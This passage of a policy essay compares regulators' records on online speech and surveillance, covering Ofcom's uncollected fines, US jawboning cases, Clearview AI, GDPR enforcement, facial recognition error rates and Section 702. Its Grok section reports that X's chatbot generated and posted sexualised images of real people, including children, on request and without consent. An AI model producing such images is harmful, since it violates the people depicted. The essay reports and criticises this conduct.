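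British police make thousands of arrests each year over offensive messages. People often blame the Online Safety Act, but most of the arrests are made under laws from 1988 and 2003, which punish the sender rather than the platform. The arrests are part of Britain's record on speech, but they are weak evidence of how Ofcom regulates.

#### Benefits to children

The checks changed what adults and children did online, but it is less clear how much they helped children. Similarweb estimated that British visits to Pornhub fell 47 per cent in the first two weeks. Some of the missing visitors were probably adults who disliked the checks, and others had probably installed a VPN, which makes a user appear to be in another country. British use of VPNs rose sharply at the same time. Traffic figures are no substitute for following a group of children over time and asking what they have seen, on smaller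 sites as well as famous ones.

The evidence that enforcement makes companies comply is firmer. In September 2026, Ofcom fined a pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks, plus £30,000 for ignoring a request for information, and the site introduced checks (Ofcom, 2026). X also changed its systems after Ofcom found that some accounts could see age-restricted pornography without verification. Later in September, Ofcom opened an investigation into whether Pornhub's checks were good enough.

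#### Fines that nobody pays

Most of the companies that Ofcom has fined have not paid. By 6 October, Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, worth more than £7 million, according to *Online Safety Act*, a letter from its head of online safety to a House of Lords committee (Griffiths, 2026). Only two of the providers had paid, and their payments came to £135,000, less than 2 per cent of the total.

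This is because Ofcom began with small, risky sites, the vast majority of them abroad. If a company has British assets, Ofcom can get a court judgment and send bailiffs. If it doesn't, Ofcom has to find its owners, some of whom have incorporated in places that keep few records, and then hope that a foreign court will recognise the judgment. Griffiths expects larger companies to pay more readily.

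As a result, the burdens are oddly distributed. The owner of a hamster forum closed a harmless site out of respect for the law, while providers that Ofcom had fined kept operating without paying their fines.

Ofcom would like stronger powers. At present it can ask a court to make payment companies or advertisers withdraw from a site, or to make internet providers block it, but generally only while the site is breaking the rules. Griffiths suggested that Parliament could also allow these orders when a company has not paid its fine, or when a site has cut off British users but could easily let them back in.

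The first proposal is reasonable, because a fine that a company can ignore does not deter anyone. The second is more troubling, because it would let Ofcom seek an order against a foreign site even if the site blocks British visitors, which is the most direct way to obey a law it disagrees with. He also raised the possibility of letting Ofcom order urgent interim action without going to court first, though he accepted that such a power would need limits and safeguards.

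#### Challenges in court

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, challenged the rules that determine which services face the heaviest duties. It feared having to verify the identity of volunteer editors, some of whom write about dangerous governments. The High Court rejected the claim in August 2025, but the judge warned that the ruling did not permit applying the Act in a way that seriously impeded Wikipedia. The foundation could bring a new case if that happened.

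The anonymous message boards 4chan and Kiwi Farms instead sued Ofcom in an American court that month. Their lawyers include Byrne, who objected to Amodei's embedded evaluators. They argue that a British regulator cannot enforce its speech rules against American companies with no presence in Britain. Ofcom says a site with British users must obey British law. Both can be right within their own legal systems, which is another reason the fines are hard to collect.

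### The images made with Grok

In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok, X's built-in AI chatbot, to undress people in photographs. Grok did so and posted the results publicly. According to Computer Weekly, the research group AI Forensics examined material from 25 December to 1 January and found that more than half showed people in "minimal attire". About four-fifths of those people appeared to be women.

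Some of the images showed children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) gives a figure of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, an estimate the Center for Countering Digital Hate extrapolated from a sample. Even a much lower number would be a serious documented harm.

There was little legal doubt about the worst of this material, and regulators opened cases quickly. Ofcom began a formal investigation on 12 January 2026. Three days later, X told Ofcom that it had stopped the Grok account from making intimate images of people. The Commission opened a case on 26 January. Indonesia and Malaysia acted even sooner, temporarily blocking Grok altogether, which also cut off everyone using it lawfully.

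The investigations have been much slower since then. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), updated on 14 October, shows that the British case was still open after nine months, with no provisional finding against X. Ofcom had dropped the questions about children's access to pornography, at least for now, to concentrate on illegal content. The Commission had not finished its investigation by early December either.

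X may not have fixed the problem in January. Grok was still producing sexualised images on request, even when users told it that the person had not consented, according to investigative findings reported by Reuters and cited in The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

Ofcom says in its defence that it has to be fair. It must let a company respond to the evidence, publish a provisional decision, and then hear from the company again before making a final decision. Ofcom can also point out that X changed Grok within three days of the investigation starting. Ofcom may have contributed to the change, but X was also facing public outrage and government bans elsewhere, so nobody can say how much credit Ofcom deserves.

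Another part of the defence is that the law has a gap. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* reported Ofcom's warning that it has limited power over chatbots that people use outside a social network. The Act might therefore cover an image that Grok posts on X but not the same image if Grok makes it in a separate app.

Vergnolle, by contrast, thinks Europe already had suitable rules and failed to enforce them. The Digital Services Act requires X to identify and reduce the risks of its service. X has published three yearly reports, none of which assessed Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She concludes that X should have assessed Grok because it was either part of X's service or closely connected to it.

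She therefore doubts that Europe needed the AI Act's new ban on "nudification" tools. Her evidence about X's reports is a strong argument for enforcing the older Digital Services Act, but it doesn't make the ban useless. The Digital Services Act covers how platforms manage risk, while the ban applies to AI systems themselves, including those with no connection to a large platform. The ban will have little effect, however, if regulators take a year to apply it.

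PoliticsHome's *Ofcom Launches Formal Investigation Into X Over Alleged Grok Sexualised Imagery* (2026) reported that Musk accused the British government of wanting to suppress free speech. That is a poor defence of sexual images of children, which are illegal in both Britain and the United States. It would be a better objection to blocking X nationwide, which would remove millions of people's lawful posts along with the illegal images. Ofcom would have to persuade a court that such a block was proportionate, and it has not asked for one.

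### American officials and the platforms

In the United States, arguments about government censorship mostly concern official pressure. The Supreme Court decided two cases about such pressure in 2024, and their results look contradictory at first.

In *NRA v. Vullo*, the National Rifle Association, a gun rights group, sued Maria Vullo, who had regulated insurance companies in New York. It alleged that she had pressed insurers to stop doing business with it because of its views, and had offered to overlook their unrelated violations if they did. All nine justices agreed that this, if true, would violate the First Amendment. The *Rosado v. Bondi Complaint* (2026) quotes the ruling's central principle, that an official "cannot do indirectly what she is barred from doing directly".

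*Murthy v. Missouri* concerned the Biden administration's contacts with social media companies over posts about Covid-19 and elections. Two states and five individuals sued. The Supreme Court ruled against them by six votes to three, without deciding whether officials had violated the Constitution. It held that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the right to bring the case, because they had not shown that officials were likely to cause the removal of their posts in future. The court noted that the platforms had their own reasons to moderate such posts and had started doing so before many of the contacts.

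The Biden administration said it had urged companies to act responsibly during the pandemic and had left the decisions to them. In August 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, told Congress that officials had "repeatedly pressured" his company for months over Covid posts, including humour and satire, but that Meta had made its own decisions. It may be true both that officials applied pressure and that Meta decided for itself, which makes it hard for people whose posts have disappeared to prove the cause.

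#### The group and the app

The same kind of claim succeeded in 2026 against officials of the opposite party. Kassandra Rosado had created a Facebook group where people in Chicago shared sightings of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agents. Mark Hodges had created Eyes Up, an app for sharing and preserving videos of ICE operations. In October 2025, Facebook disabled the group and Apple removed the app from its store.

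Pam Bondi, then the attorney general, and Kristi Noem, then the homeland security secretary, publicly took credit for removals, saying that such tools endangered officers by identifying them. Apple also cited safety concerns when it told a member of Congress why it had removed ICEBlock, a better-known app for reporting where agents are, according to AppleInsider's *Safety concerns forced ICEblock removal, Apple tells lawmaker* (2026). ICEBlock's developer has brought a separate lawsuit, according to Michigan Public (2025).

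Rosado and Hodges's company sued in February 2026. On 17 April, Judge Jorge Alonso found that they were likely to win. Eric Goldman's blog post *The Federal Government Used Jawboning to Censor ICE Transparency Initiatives* (2026) quotes the opinion at length. Three facts connected the removals to the government:

- Facebook and Apple had already reviewed the group and the app and found them acceptable.
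- Both companies changed their minds immediately after officials contacted them.
- Bondi and Noem then claimed credit in public.

Alonso also thought that the officials had demanded the removals and hinted that the companies might face prosecution. The plaintiffs in *Murthy* could not establish these links, so the two results are easier to reconcile than they appear from the political arguments about them.

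On 4 August the judge refused the government's request to dismiss the suit, according to Clearinghouse's *Case: Rosado v. Bondi*, an entry in a database of civil rights lawsuits. On 12 November the government agreed to make the injunction permanent, according to FIRE's *VICTORY*, an announcement from the free speech group that represented the plaintiffs. That agreement ended the case without a trial.

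The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Order Granting Plaintiff’s Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), issued on 5 May, bars officials at the two departments from taking any action, "formal or informal", to demand that the companies suppress the group or the app, or to pressure them to do so. It also required the officials to notify Facebook and Apple of the order. But the order covers only one group and one app, and the companies remain free to decide whether to restore them.

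Rosado and Hodges won their legal argument, but only more than a year after the removals. By then, many of the immigration operations that people wanted to record were over. Officials who break this rule may also not have to pay damages themselves. In 2025 an appeals court held that Vullo was immune from the NRA's claim for damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

A more careful official might not have lost. Eric Goldman's blog raises the possibility that Bondi and Noem could have simply thanked the companies for their help. If they had kept quiet, Rosado might never have learned that the government was involved. The case gives good protection against officials who boast about their involvement, but much less against those who don't.

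A promise against censorship does little without a way to enforce it. AEI's *Online Speech and Jawboning Hypocrisy* points out that President Trump had signed an executive order that called government censorship "intolerable in a free society" and pledged that no federal employee would engage in it. Within nine months, members of his cabinet were demanding removals.

### Bangladesh's ordinance

In Bangladesh, officials have used laws on online harm to imprison people for criticism. The Digital Security Act of 2018 made it a crime to publish various kinds of false, offensive or defamatory material, and police could make many arrests without a warrant. The government told parliament that there had been 7,001 cases under the act by the end of January 2023. One of the accused, the writer Mushtaq Ahmed, died in prison in 2021 after nine months in detention over posts that criticised the government's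 response to the pandemic. A replacement law in 2023 reduced some sentences but kept most of the offences.

Bangladesh's interim government replaced that law in May 2025 with the Cyber Security Ordinance, which Adams and colleagues commend in the Global Index on Responsible AI. The ordinance improved on the old law by dropping nine of its most abused sections, including the one on defamation, and cancelling cases brought under them. The government's law adviser said those sections had accounted for 95 per cent of all cases. The ordinance also created offences for harmful acts such as online sexual blackmail.

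Free-expression groups, including ARTICLE 19 and Transparency International Bangladesh, objected during the drafting that the new law still gave officials too much discretion. The ordinance keeps an offence of inciting religious or ethnic hatred, and it lets authorities seek to block content they consider a threat to national unity, security or public order. Police can still search and arrest without a warrant in some circumstances. An official could interpret any of these provisions in a way that allows its use against a critic of the government.

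The praise and the objections are compatible, because the Index gives credit for having a framework, while the campaigners ask what a hostile official could do with the wording. By the campaigners' test, the ordinance is better than its predecessors but still dangerous. The Index's evidence ends four months after the ordinance appeared, too soon to show how police have used it. In Bangladesh, an ordinance lapses unless parliament approves it soon after reconvening, so its best or worst features may depend on the next government.

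### What the better-handled cases have in common

Of these cases, the Commission's fine on X is the best handled with regard to lawful speech. The Commission named the company, stated which duties it had broken and left it free to appeal. The violations concerned honesty and access to data, so X could correct them without changing what its users were allowed to say. By contrast, American officials who acted against Eyes Up issued no order, cited no law that the app had broken and dealt only with Apple, which had less reason than Hodges to fight back.

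A right of appeal for the company is not enough, because its interests differ from those of the person who wrote the post. Apple, for example, complied with the government's demand when it could have refused. The Digital Services Act lets speakers appeal too, but it would not necessarily reveal a government's private request. A rule requiring officials to publish such requests would have helped the plaintiffs in both *Murthy* and the Illinois case.

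Fair procedure takes time, but the people in Grok's images needed help within hours. Regulators could order a company to switch off, for a few weeks, the function that makes illegal images while they investigate everything else at the normal speed. In Grok's case, such an order would have been much narrower than the Indonesian and Malaysian bans and much faster than Ofcom's investigation.

Ofcom's suggested interim power could work in this way if Parliament limited it to clearly illegal material, set an early expiry date and required a court to review each order promptly. Without those limits, an official could use it to hide a news report or a political speech before explaining why.

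## Regulators' record on privacy and surveillance

Privacy regulators have the same trouble collecting fines as Ofcom, but with far larger sums. Several have found that a company broke the law and then could not make the company stop. In other cases the surveillance comes from the state, which orders companies to keep data readable or lets police and intelligence agencies search it. A better-funded privacy regulator could help enforce the law against companies but would often have no authority over state surveillance.

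### Clearview AI

Clearview AI, an American company, built its database with software that copies photographs of people from social networks, news sites and other public web pages. The software saves the address of each page and turns each face into a list of numbers, called a faceprint. When a police officer uploads a picture of a stranger, it finds the most similar faceprints and shows the matching photographs with links to their sources, which often lead to the person's name. The New York Times revealed the company's work in January 2020, when the database held about 3 billion images. Clearview has since said it holds more than 60 billion.

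European law treats a faceprint used to identify someone as especially sensitive data. Clearview had not asked anyone for consent, and five national regulators fined it.

| Country | Decision | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | Early 2022 | €20 million |
| Britain | May 2022 | £7.5 million |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million, plus €5.2 million in 2023 for not complying |
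| Netherlands | September 2024 | €30.5 million |

The four EU countries' fines against Clearview total €95.7 million. None of their regulators had announced collecting any of it by October 2025, when noyb, an Austrian privacy group, filed a criminal complaint against the company and its managers. In *60 miliard tváří*, a Czech article on face search engines, Vlačihová describes Clearview as a test of Europe's tools for enforcing privacy rights and says the test is going badly.

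The fines have stalled for the same reason as many of Ofcom's. Clearview has no assets in Europe, and American courts traditionally refuse to collect penalties for foreign governments. A company that sells to Europeans might pay anyway to protect its business there, but Clearview mostly sells to American police and government agencies. Cushing and Masnick, who write for the blog Techdirt, list Immigration and Customs Enforcement among its customers, so the US government has little reason to help European regulators. The AI Act's ban on building such databases will face the same obstacle.

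Authorities can put pressure on managers more easily than on a company without European assets. In 2024 the Dutch regulator said it was examining whether it could hold Clearview's directors personally responsible, and in its complaint noyb asks Austrian prosecutors to consider criminal charges. An executive facing charges in Austria would have reason to avoid travelling to other EU countries.

In Britain, Clearview has fought back in court, as *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) describes. In 2023 a tribunal ruled that the Information Commissioner had no jurisdiction over the company. A higher tribunal allowed the Commissioner's appeal in part in October 2025, and the Court of Appeal heard Clearview's challenge to that ruling from 19 to 21 October 2026.

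British data protection law applies to a foreign company if its use of data relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in Britain. Clearview argues that it does not monitor anyone's behaviour and that a deletion order could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). It also argues that work for foreign police and security agencies falls outside British law. The campaign group Privacy International, which intervened in support of the Information Commissioner, replied that only states can claim that exemption, not private contractors.

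Privacy International's argument is stronger on policy grounds. If it were rejected, a company could gather images of the faces of a country's entire population and escape that country's privacy law by selling only to foreign governments. But even if the Commissioner wins, more than four years after the fine, the regulator will still have to find a way to collect it.

### Ten years for one complaint

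The largest technology companies have offices and money in Europe, and the main problem in regulating them there has been delay. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives the lead in cross-border cases to the regulator in the country where a company has its European headquarters. For Meta, Google, Apple, TikTok and X, that is Ireland's Data Protection Commission.

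In June 2013 Max Schrems, then an Austrian law student, complained to the Irish regulator that Facebook was sending Europeans' data to the United States, where intelligence agencies could search it. The case went to the EU's highest court twice, and each time the judges struck down the agreement that then allowed such transfers. In May 2023 the Irish regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion, the largest GDPR fine at the time, and ordered it to suspend the transfers. The regulator had not wanted to impose a fine, but the other European authorities overruled it.

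Two months later, before the order took effect, the European Commission approved a new agreement with the United States that made the transfers lawful again, so the data kept flowing even though Schrems had won his case. The Irish regulator does not deserve the blame for all ten years, because some of the delay came from the courts and from a conflict between two legal systems.

By the end of 2025, the Irish regulator had imposed just over €4 billion in fines since 2020 and collected about €20 million, or 0.5 per cent, according to figures it released under freedom of information law. That is an even smaller share than Ofcom's. Unlike in Clearview's case, most of the money is uncollected because Irish law requires a court to confirm a fine before the regulator can collect it, and the companies have appealed against nearly all the large ones. If Meta loses its appeals, it will probably have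 to pay, because it has billions of euros' worth of business in Ireland.

Appeals can take years. The Irish regulator fined WhatsApp €225 million in September 2021, and it took until February 2026 for the EU's highest court to decide that WhatsApp could challenge the European ruling behind the fine. The regulator has continued to issue fines, including one of €403 million against Google in September 2026, as Euronews' *Another Big Tech fine* (2026) reported.

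### What the GDPR changed

Companies can respond to the law even when fines remain unpaid. Meta used to treat its terms of service as permission to use people's activity for targeted advertising. After European decisions against this practice, it began asking its European users in late 2023 either to consent to such advertising or to pay for a version without it. Many privacy campaigners thought this was a poor choice to offer, and regulators have since challenged it, but it gave users a choice they had not had before.

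The Irish regulator has also shown it can move fast. In the summer of 2024, X was using Europeans' public posts to train its chatbot Grok. In August the regulator asked the High Court in Dublin for an urgent order about this one practice, and within days X agreed to suspend the training. X made the commitment permanent in September, and no fine was involved. The people in Grok's images needed roughly the same kind of action from Ofcom in January 2026.

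*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) found that websites cut their use of outside technology companies, such as advertising and analytics firms, by about 15 per cent just after the GDPR took effect. The cuts hurt small suppliers more than they hurt Google, which briefly strengthened Google's position even though the law was meant to restrain large companies. The drop had largely faded by the end of 2018.

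Demirer and colleagues (2024) found a longer-lasting change. In *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, they used records from a cloud computing provider to estimate that two years after the law took effect, European firms were storing 26 per cent less data than comparable American firms. This is good evidence that the law changed what ordinary companies did, but weaker evidence that people's privacy improved, because a firm could have deleted old server logs and kept its customers' location histories.

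### Wrongful arrests in the United States

Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 and held him for about 30 hours. After facial recognition software suggested his old licence photograph, police then put the picture in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor, who chose him. The contractor had not seen the theft and had only watched the shop's footage.

Even a real eyewitness is a poor check on a facial recognition search. The software searches millions of photographs for whoever looks most like the person on camera. If it finds the wrong person, that person will still look a lot like the thief, and a witness who sees the picture among those of five random strangers may well choose it. The witness's choice then seems to confirm the match, although it rests on the same resemblance.

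This happened again in February 2023, when Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking after a facial recognition search and a line-up in which the victim chose an old photograph of her. Woodruff was eight months pregnant, but the woman in the footage was not visibly pregnant. Prosecutors dropped the case a month later.

A Washington Post investigation in January 2025 found that police had wrongly arrested at least eight Americans after facial recognition searches. In each case, officers had skipped basic steps such as checking an alibi or comparing fingerprints. The true number is probably higher, because police often do not tell defendants that they used the software. These cases cannot give an error rate, because nobody knows how many correct arrests the searches led to, but they do show that the harm came as much from lazy police work as from bad software.

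In June 2024, more than four years after Williams's arrest, Detroit paid him $300,000 and agreed to review its earlier cases back to 2017. It also agreed that its officers would no longer arrest anyone based solely on a face search, or on a line-up that directly follows one without other evidence. That rule would have prevented both Detroit arrests, but it applies only in Detroit, and most American police departments have made no such promise.

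### Face scans in London

British police use live facial recognition, in which a camera compares everyone who walks past with a watchlist of wanted people. The Metropolitan Police, London's main force, reported that between September 2024 and September 2025 its cameras scanned about 3.15 million faces and produced 2,077 alerts. Ten of the alerts were false, and the operations led to 962 arrests.

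By these figures, the system wrongly flagged about one face in 315,000, and about one alert in 200 was wrong. The rates differ because the first divides the ten mistakes by the number of faces scanned, while the second divides them by the number of alerts. The second rate matters to police because they stop people who trigger alerts, and it depends heavily on how rare wanted people are. Almost everyone who walks past a camera is not on the list, so even a tiny error rate can produce mistakes when millions of faces are scanned.

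The table shows what would have happened with the same crowd and the same 2,067 correct alerts if the software had been less accurate.

| Faces wrongly flagged | False alerts | Share of alerts that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 315,000 (reported) | 10 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 315 | 13% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,147 | 60% |

A vendor could truthfully call the system in the last row 99.9 per cent accurate per scan, even though most of the people it flagged would be innocent. Something like this happened at the 2017 Champions League football final in Cardiff, where South Wales Police's early system produced 2,470 alerts, of which 2,297 were wrong.

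The technology has clearly improved since then, and the Metropolitan Police's figures are a fair answer to people who still quote Cardiff. But they do not show how it would perform on a larger scale. A national network that scanned 50 million faces a day at London's error rate would produce about 160 false alerts a day, or 58,000 a year. A longer watchlist would produce more, because the software compares each face with every entry and each comparison could produce a mistake.

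Eight of London's ten false alerts involved Black people. Ten cases are too few to establish a pattern, but there is better evidence about a different system, which British police use to search stored photographs. Tests that the Home Office published in December 2025 found that, at one setting, searches for people who were not in the database wrongly returned a match for 0.04 per cent of white people, 4 per cent of Asian people and 5.5 per cent of Black people. Police leaders already knew about this bias. The Guardian reported that they had told forces to demand a closer match, which reduced the bias, and then reversed the instruction because the share of searches producing a possible lead had fallen from 56 to 14 per cent.

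That decision is harder to defend than a software error because the police had a way to protect people and gave it up to get more leads. The Home Office said it had bought a new algorithm that showed no significant bias in testing.

British courts have restrained live facial recognition once, in 2020, when the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used it unlawfully because the rules left officers too much choice about whom to put on a watchlist and where to place cameras. Forces then wrote tighter policies and kept using the technology. The government began consulting on a dedicated law in December 2025, but the next month it announced an expansion from 10 camera vans to 50. Ministers argue that the cameras find dangerous people whom officers would otherwise miss, and 962 arrests in a year support that argument. Passing the law before buying the vans would still have been sensible.

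### Britain's order to Apple

In early 2025 the British government gave Apple a technical capability notice under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. Such a notice requires a company to keep the ability to produce readable data when an agency later presents a warrant, but does not itself require the company to hand over any data.

The dispute concerns Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting for iCloud, Apple's online storage service. Normally Apple encrypts people's backups and photographs but holds the keys in its data centres, so it can unlock them when the law requires. With the setting on, only the user's devices hold the keys to most of the data. Apple cannot unlock the backups and photographs for the police, and a hacker who breaks into Apple's data centres cannot read them. Apple still holds the keys to iCloud email, contacts and calendars.

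Apple withdrew the setting for new British users in February 2025. American officials objected to the order, partly because it reportedly reached beyond Britain, and the British government reportedly withdrew the order. *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the government then issued a second notice covering only British users, which Apple has challenged. Privacy International's *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers* describes a separate case that the organisation began with the rights group Liberty and others in March 2025.

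For nearly two years, UK ministers would neither confirm nor deny that they had given Apple a technical capability notice concerning encryption. They told the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court for national security cases, that admitting the notice existed would damage national security. The tribunal rejected that argument on 19 November 2026 in *Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others* (2026). The judges noted that "anyone with even a passing interest" already knew about it, as quoted in Stanciuc's *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* (2026). They also inferred that the government had authorised some of the briefings behind the press reports, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026).

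The government defends the notice by arguing that terrorists, child abusers and organised criminals should not be able to put evidence beyond a judge's reach. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) includes a statement in which a spokesperson compared an online account to a home, a parcel or a car, which police can search with a judge's permission. The spokesperson said that Apple had helped the police for years and that the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability to do so".

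The comparison with a house works for the warrant but not for the notice. When a judge lets police break down one suspect's door, everyone else's locks still work as well as before. Apple cannot keep a key for suspects only, because it doesn't know in advance who they will be. It must either hold keys for all British users or stop offering the stronger setting. Either way, millions of people who aren't suspected of anything lose some protection against hackers. The government could reasonably answer that iCloud worked this way for everyone until 2022, and that most people never turned the setting on. That makes the loss smaller, but it also makes it unclear how much extra evidence the police would gain.

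On 21 November, new British users still could not turn the setting on. Apple has said that existing users will have to turn it off to keep their accounts, but by then it had not set a deadline. The tribunal has not yet considered whether the notice, which the government wanted to keep secret from users, is lawful. That hearing should take place in the first half of 2027, when British users will have waited two years for a ruling.

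### The European proposal to scan messages

In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a law that would let authorities order messaging services to scan for child sexual abuse material. Companies were already reporting tens of millions of images and videos a year worldwide, and these reports had helped police find and rescue children. But scanning was voluntary, and most reports came from a handful of companies. The Commission was concerned that police would lose these leads if a company stopped scanning or encrypted its service.

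Services can find known images by comparing each picture's digital fingerprint with a list of fingerprints from earlier cases. New images and attempts to groom children are harder to detect, because software has to estimate what a picture or conversation shows. End-to-end encryption prevents even the service from reading messages, so the scan would have to run on the user's phone before a message is sent. Phones would then check everyone's private messages on the state's behalf, including those of people under no suspicion.

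The arithmetic from London applies here on a far larger scale. If Europeans sent a billion pictures a day and software wrongly flagged one in 100,000, it would produce 10,000 false reports a day, many of them perhaps about people's pictures of their own children at the beach. Germany's federal police found that about 48 per cent of the roughly 205,700 reports they received from the American clearing house in 2024 concerned nothing criminal under German law. The rest included crimes that the police might otherwise have missed.

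The European Parliament voted in 2023 to exclude end-to-end encrypted messages from scanning orders and to limit the orders to people or groups under suspicion. National governments disagreed until November 2025, when they settled on a position that would drop compulsory scanning and make permanent a temporary exemption from privacy law that let companies scan voluntarily. That exemption lapsed on 3 April 2026 after Parliament and the governments failed to agree on extending it.

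Unlike the order to Apple, this proposal was public from the start. Campaigners, cryptographers and child protection groups could read the text and argue about it, and legislators dropped its most intrusive part. Children were among those harmed by the long argument, because legislators spent four years without agreeing on any permanent law, even the less controversial plan for an EU centre to support victims and investigators.

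### Section 702

Section 702 of America's Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress passed in 2008, let intelligence agencies require American phone and internet companies to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad. Schrems had complained about this kind of access. A special court approved the general procedures once a year but not the individual targets. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2026) reported 349,823 targets in 2025, a fifth more than the year before.

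The government collects Americans' messages when they write to or hear from a surveillance target. The main dispute is over the FBI's ability to search the collected material for an American's name or email address without a warrant, which it would normally need to read that person's messages. A court opinion that the government released in 2023 described more than 278,000 improper searches, including searches for people at racial justice protests, suspects in the Capitol riot and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

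The number of searches has since fallen sharply. *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), a government fact sheet, gives the FBI's totals:

| Year | Searches for Americans' data |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

The fact sheet also reports that 98.9 per cent of reviewed searches followed the rules. This is evidence that stricter internal approval, which Congress wrote into law in 2024, can reduce intrusion without a warrant. It doesn't show that the remaining searches were justified, because the executive branch both conducts and reviews them. The rise in 2025, which ODNI describes as slight, was 34 per cent.

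Michigan Public reported that, according to the government, Section 702 supplies information for more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing. The Senate Republican Leader's *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse* (2026) adds that it has helped against drug trafficking and in negotiations over American hostages. These are good reasons to collect foreigners' communications, but they are less relevant to whether the FBI should need a warrant to search them for information about an American.

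The government's best argument against a warrant is that agents sometimes search for victims, such as a company under attack by foreign hackers, and could not show a judge that the victim had done anything wrong. But Congress could exempt such cases. A 2024 amendment would have required a warrant except in emergencies, with consent, or for some searches about cyberattacks, but it failed in the House in a 212–212 tie.

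In 2026 disagreement in Congress blocked renewal of the FISA surveillance program. Seven Republicans joined Democrats to stop an extension in the Senate on 5 June, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears*. Six days later the House voted 218 to 198 against another extension, as *House Rejects Bill To Renew Warrantless Spy Powers* (2026) reported. Some members wanted a warrant requirement. Many Democrats also distrusted President Trump's choice of Bill Pulte, a housing official loyal to him, as temporary head of the intelligence office.

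Section 702 ceased to be law on 12 June, but the surveillance continued. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that orders already in force remain valid until they expire, and in March the court had reportedly approved a year of collection. The Brennan Center, a legal advocacy group, had pointed this out before the deadline, when supporters were warning that the programme would "go dark". Companies must still comply with the orders, and the court still oversees them. The current approval runs until 17 March 2027. After that, agencies would generally need a separate court order for each target, with evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

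Supporters in both parties now want to restore the law before a new Congress with Democratic majorities takes office in January. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a plan to add it to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat who has sought a warrant rule for years, told Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, that he had never felt so close to real reform. The outcome was still open on 18 November, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

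More than 25 civil society groups have asked Congress to settle the warrant question first and to stop agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a court order to get. If Congress required warrants but still allowed these purchases, agencies would have an obvious way round the requirement. Neither change would protect foreigners, who are the programme's only official targets.

### Rite Aid and the Illinois law

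Two American cases went better, and both involved companies with business at stake in their home country. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of its shops between 2012 and 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters. Staff added blurry pictures from security cameras and phones to the watchlist, and the company did not test whether the system worked. In one five-day period, the software produced more than 900 alerts for one person in over 130 shops across the country. Employees followed, searched or accused innocent customers, including an 11-year-old girl.

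In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years. The company also had to delete the pictures it had collected and any algorithms developed from them, and tell its contractors to do the same. The FTC relied on its general power over unfair business practices and on an older order about Rite Aid's data security, so it didn't need an AI law.

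The order against Rite Aid banned the harmful practice and took away what the company had gained from it, which a fine alone would not have done. But Rite Aid had already stopped using the system in 2020, after a Reuters investigation, and customers received no money under the order. Rite Aid went bankrupt and closed its last shops in October 2025, so the order now serves mainly as a warning to other retailers.

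The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires companies to get written consent before collecting someone's faceprint or fingerprint. People can sue a company that violates their rights under the act without waiting for a regulator to open a case. They can claim $1,000, or $5,000 if the company acted intentionally or recklessly, and don't have to prove any further injury.

Facebook paid $650 million in 2021 to settle a claim over software that suggested names for faces in users' photos. About 1.6 million people received several hundred dollars each. Later that year the company shut down the feature worldwide and deleted more than a billion faceprints. It cited wider concerns about the technology, so the lawsuit was probably only one of its reasons, but few privacy fines have preceded a change of that size.

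The law has also produced absurd results. In 2023 the state's highest court ruled that a company violated the law each time it scanned the same person without consent. White Castle, a hamburger chain whose staff used fingerprints to unlock their computers, estimated that it could owe $17 billion. Legislators fixed this in 2024 by limiting each person to one award. A right to sue needs a sensible cap on damages, or a careless employer may owe more than a company that sells surveillance.

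The Illinois law even had some success against Clearview. In a 2022 settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union, the company agreed to stop selling its face database to most private businesses anywhere in the United States. That is more than any European regulator has achieved. In a later class action for compensation, Clearview had little cash, so the parties agreed to give the victims a share in the company's future value. In July 2026 an appeals court threw out the deal because nobody representing the nationwide class had agreed to its comparatively "meager" benefits, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift*.

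The Illinois law does not apply to state and local government, so nobody can use it to sue a police force over a face search. In the 2022 settlement, Clearview also promised not to sell to police in Illinois, but that promise expires in May 2027.

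## Whether AI safety measures increase or limit surveillance and censorship

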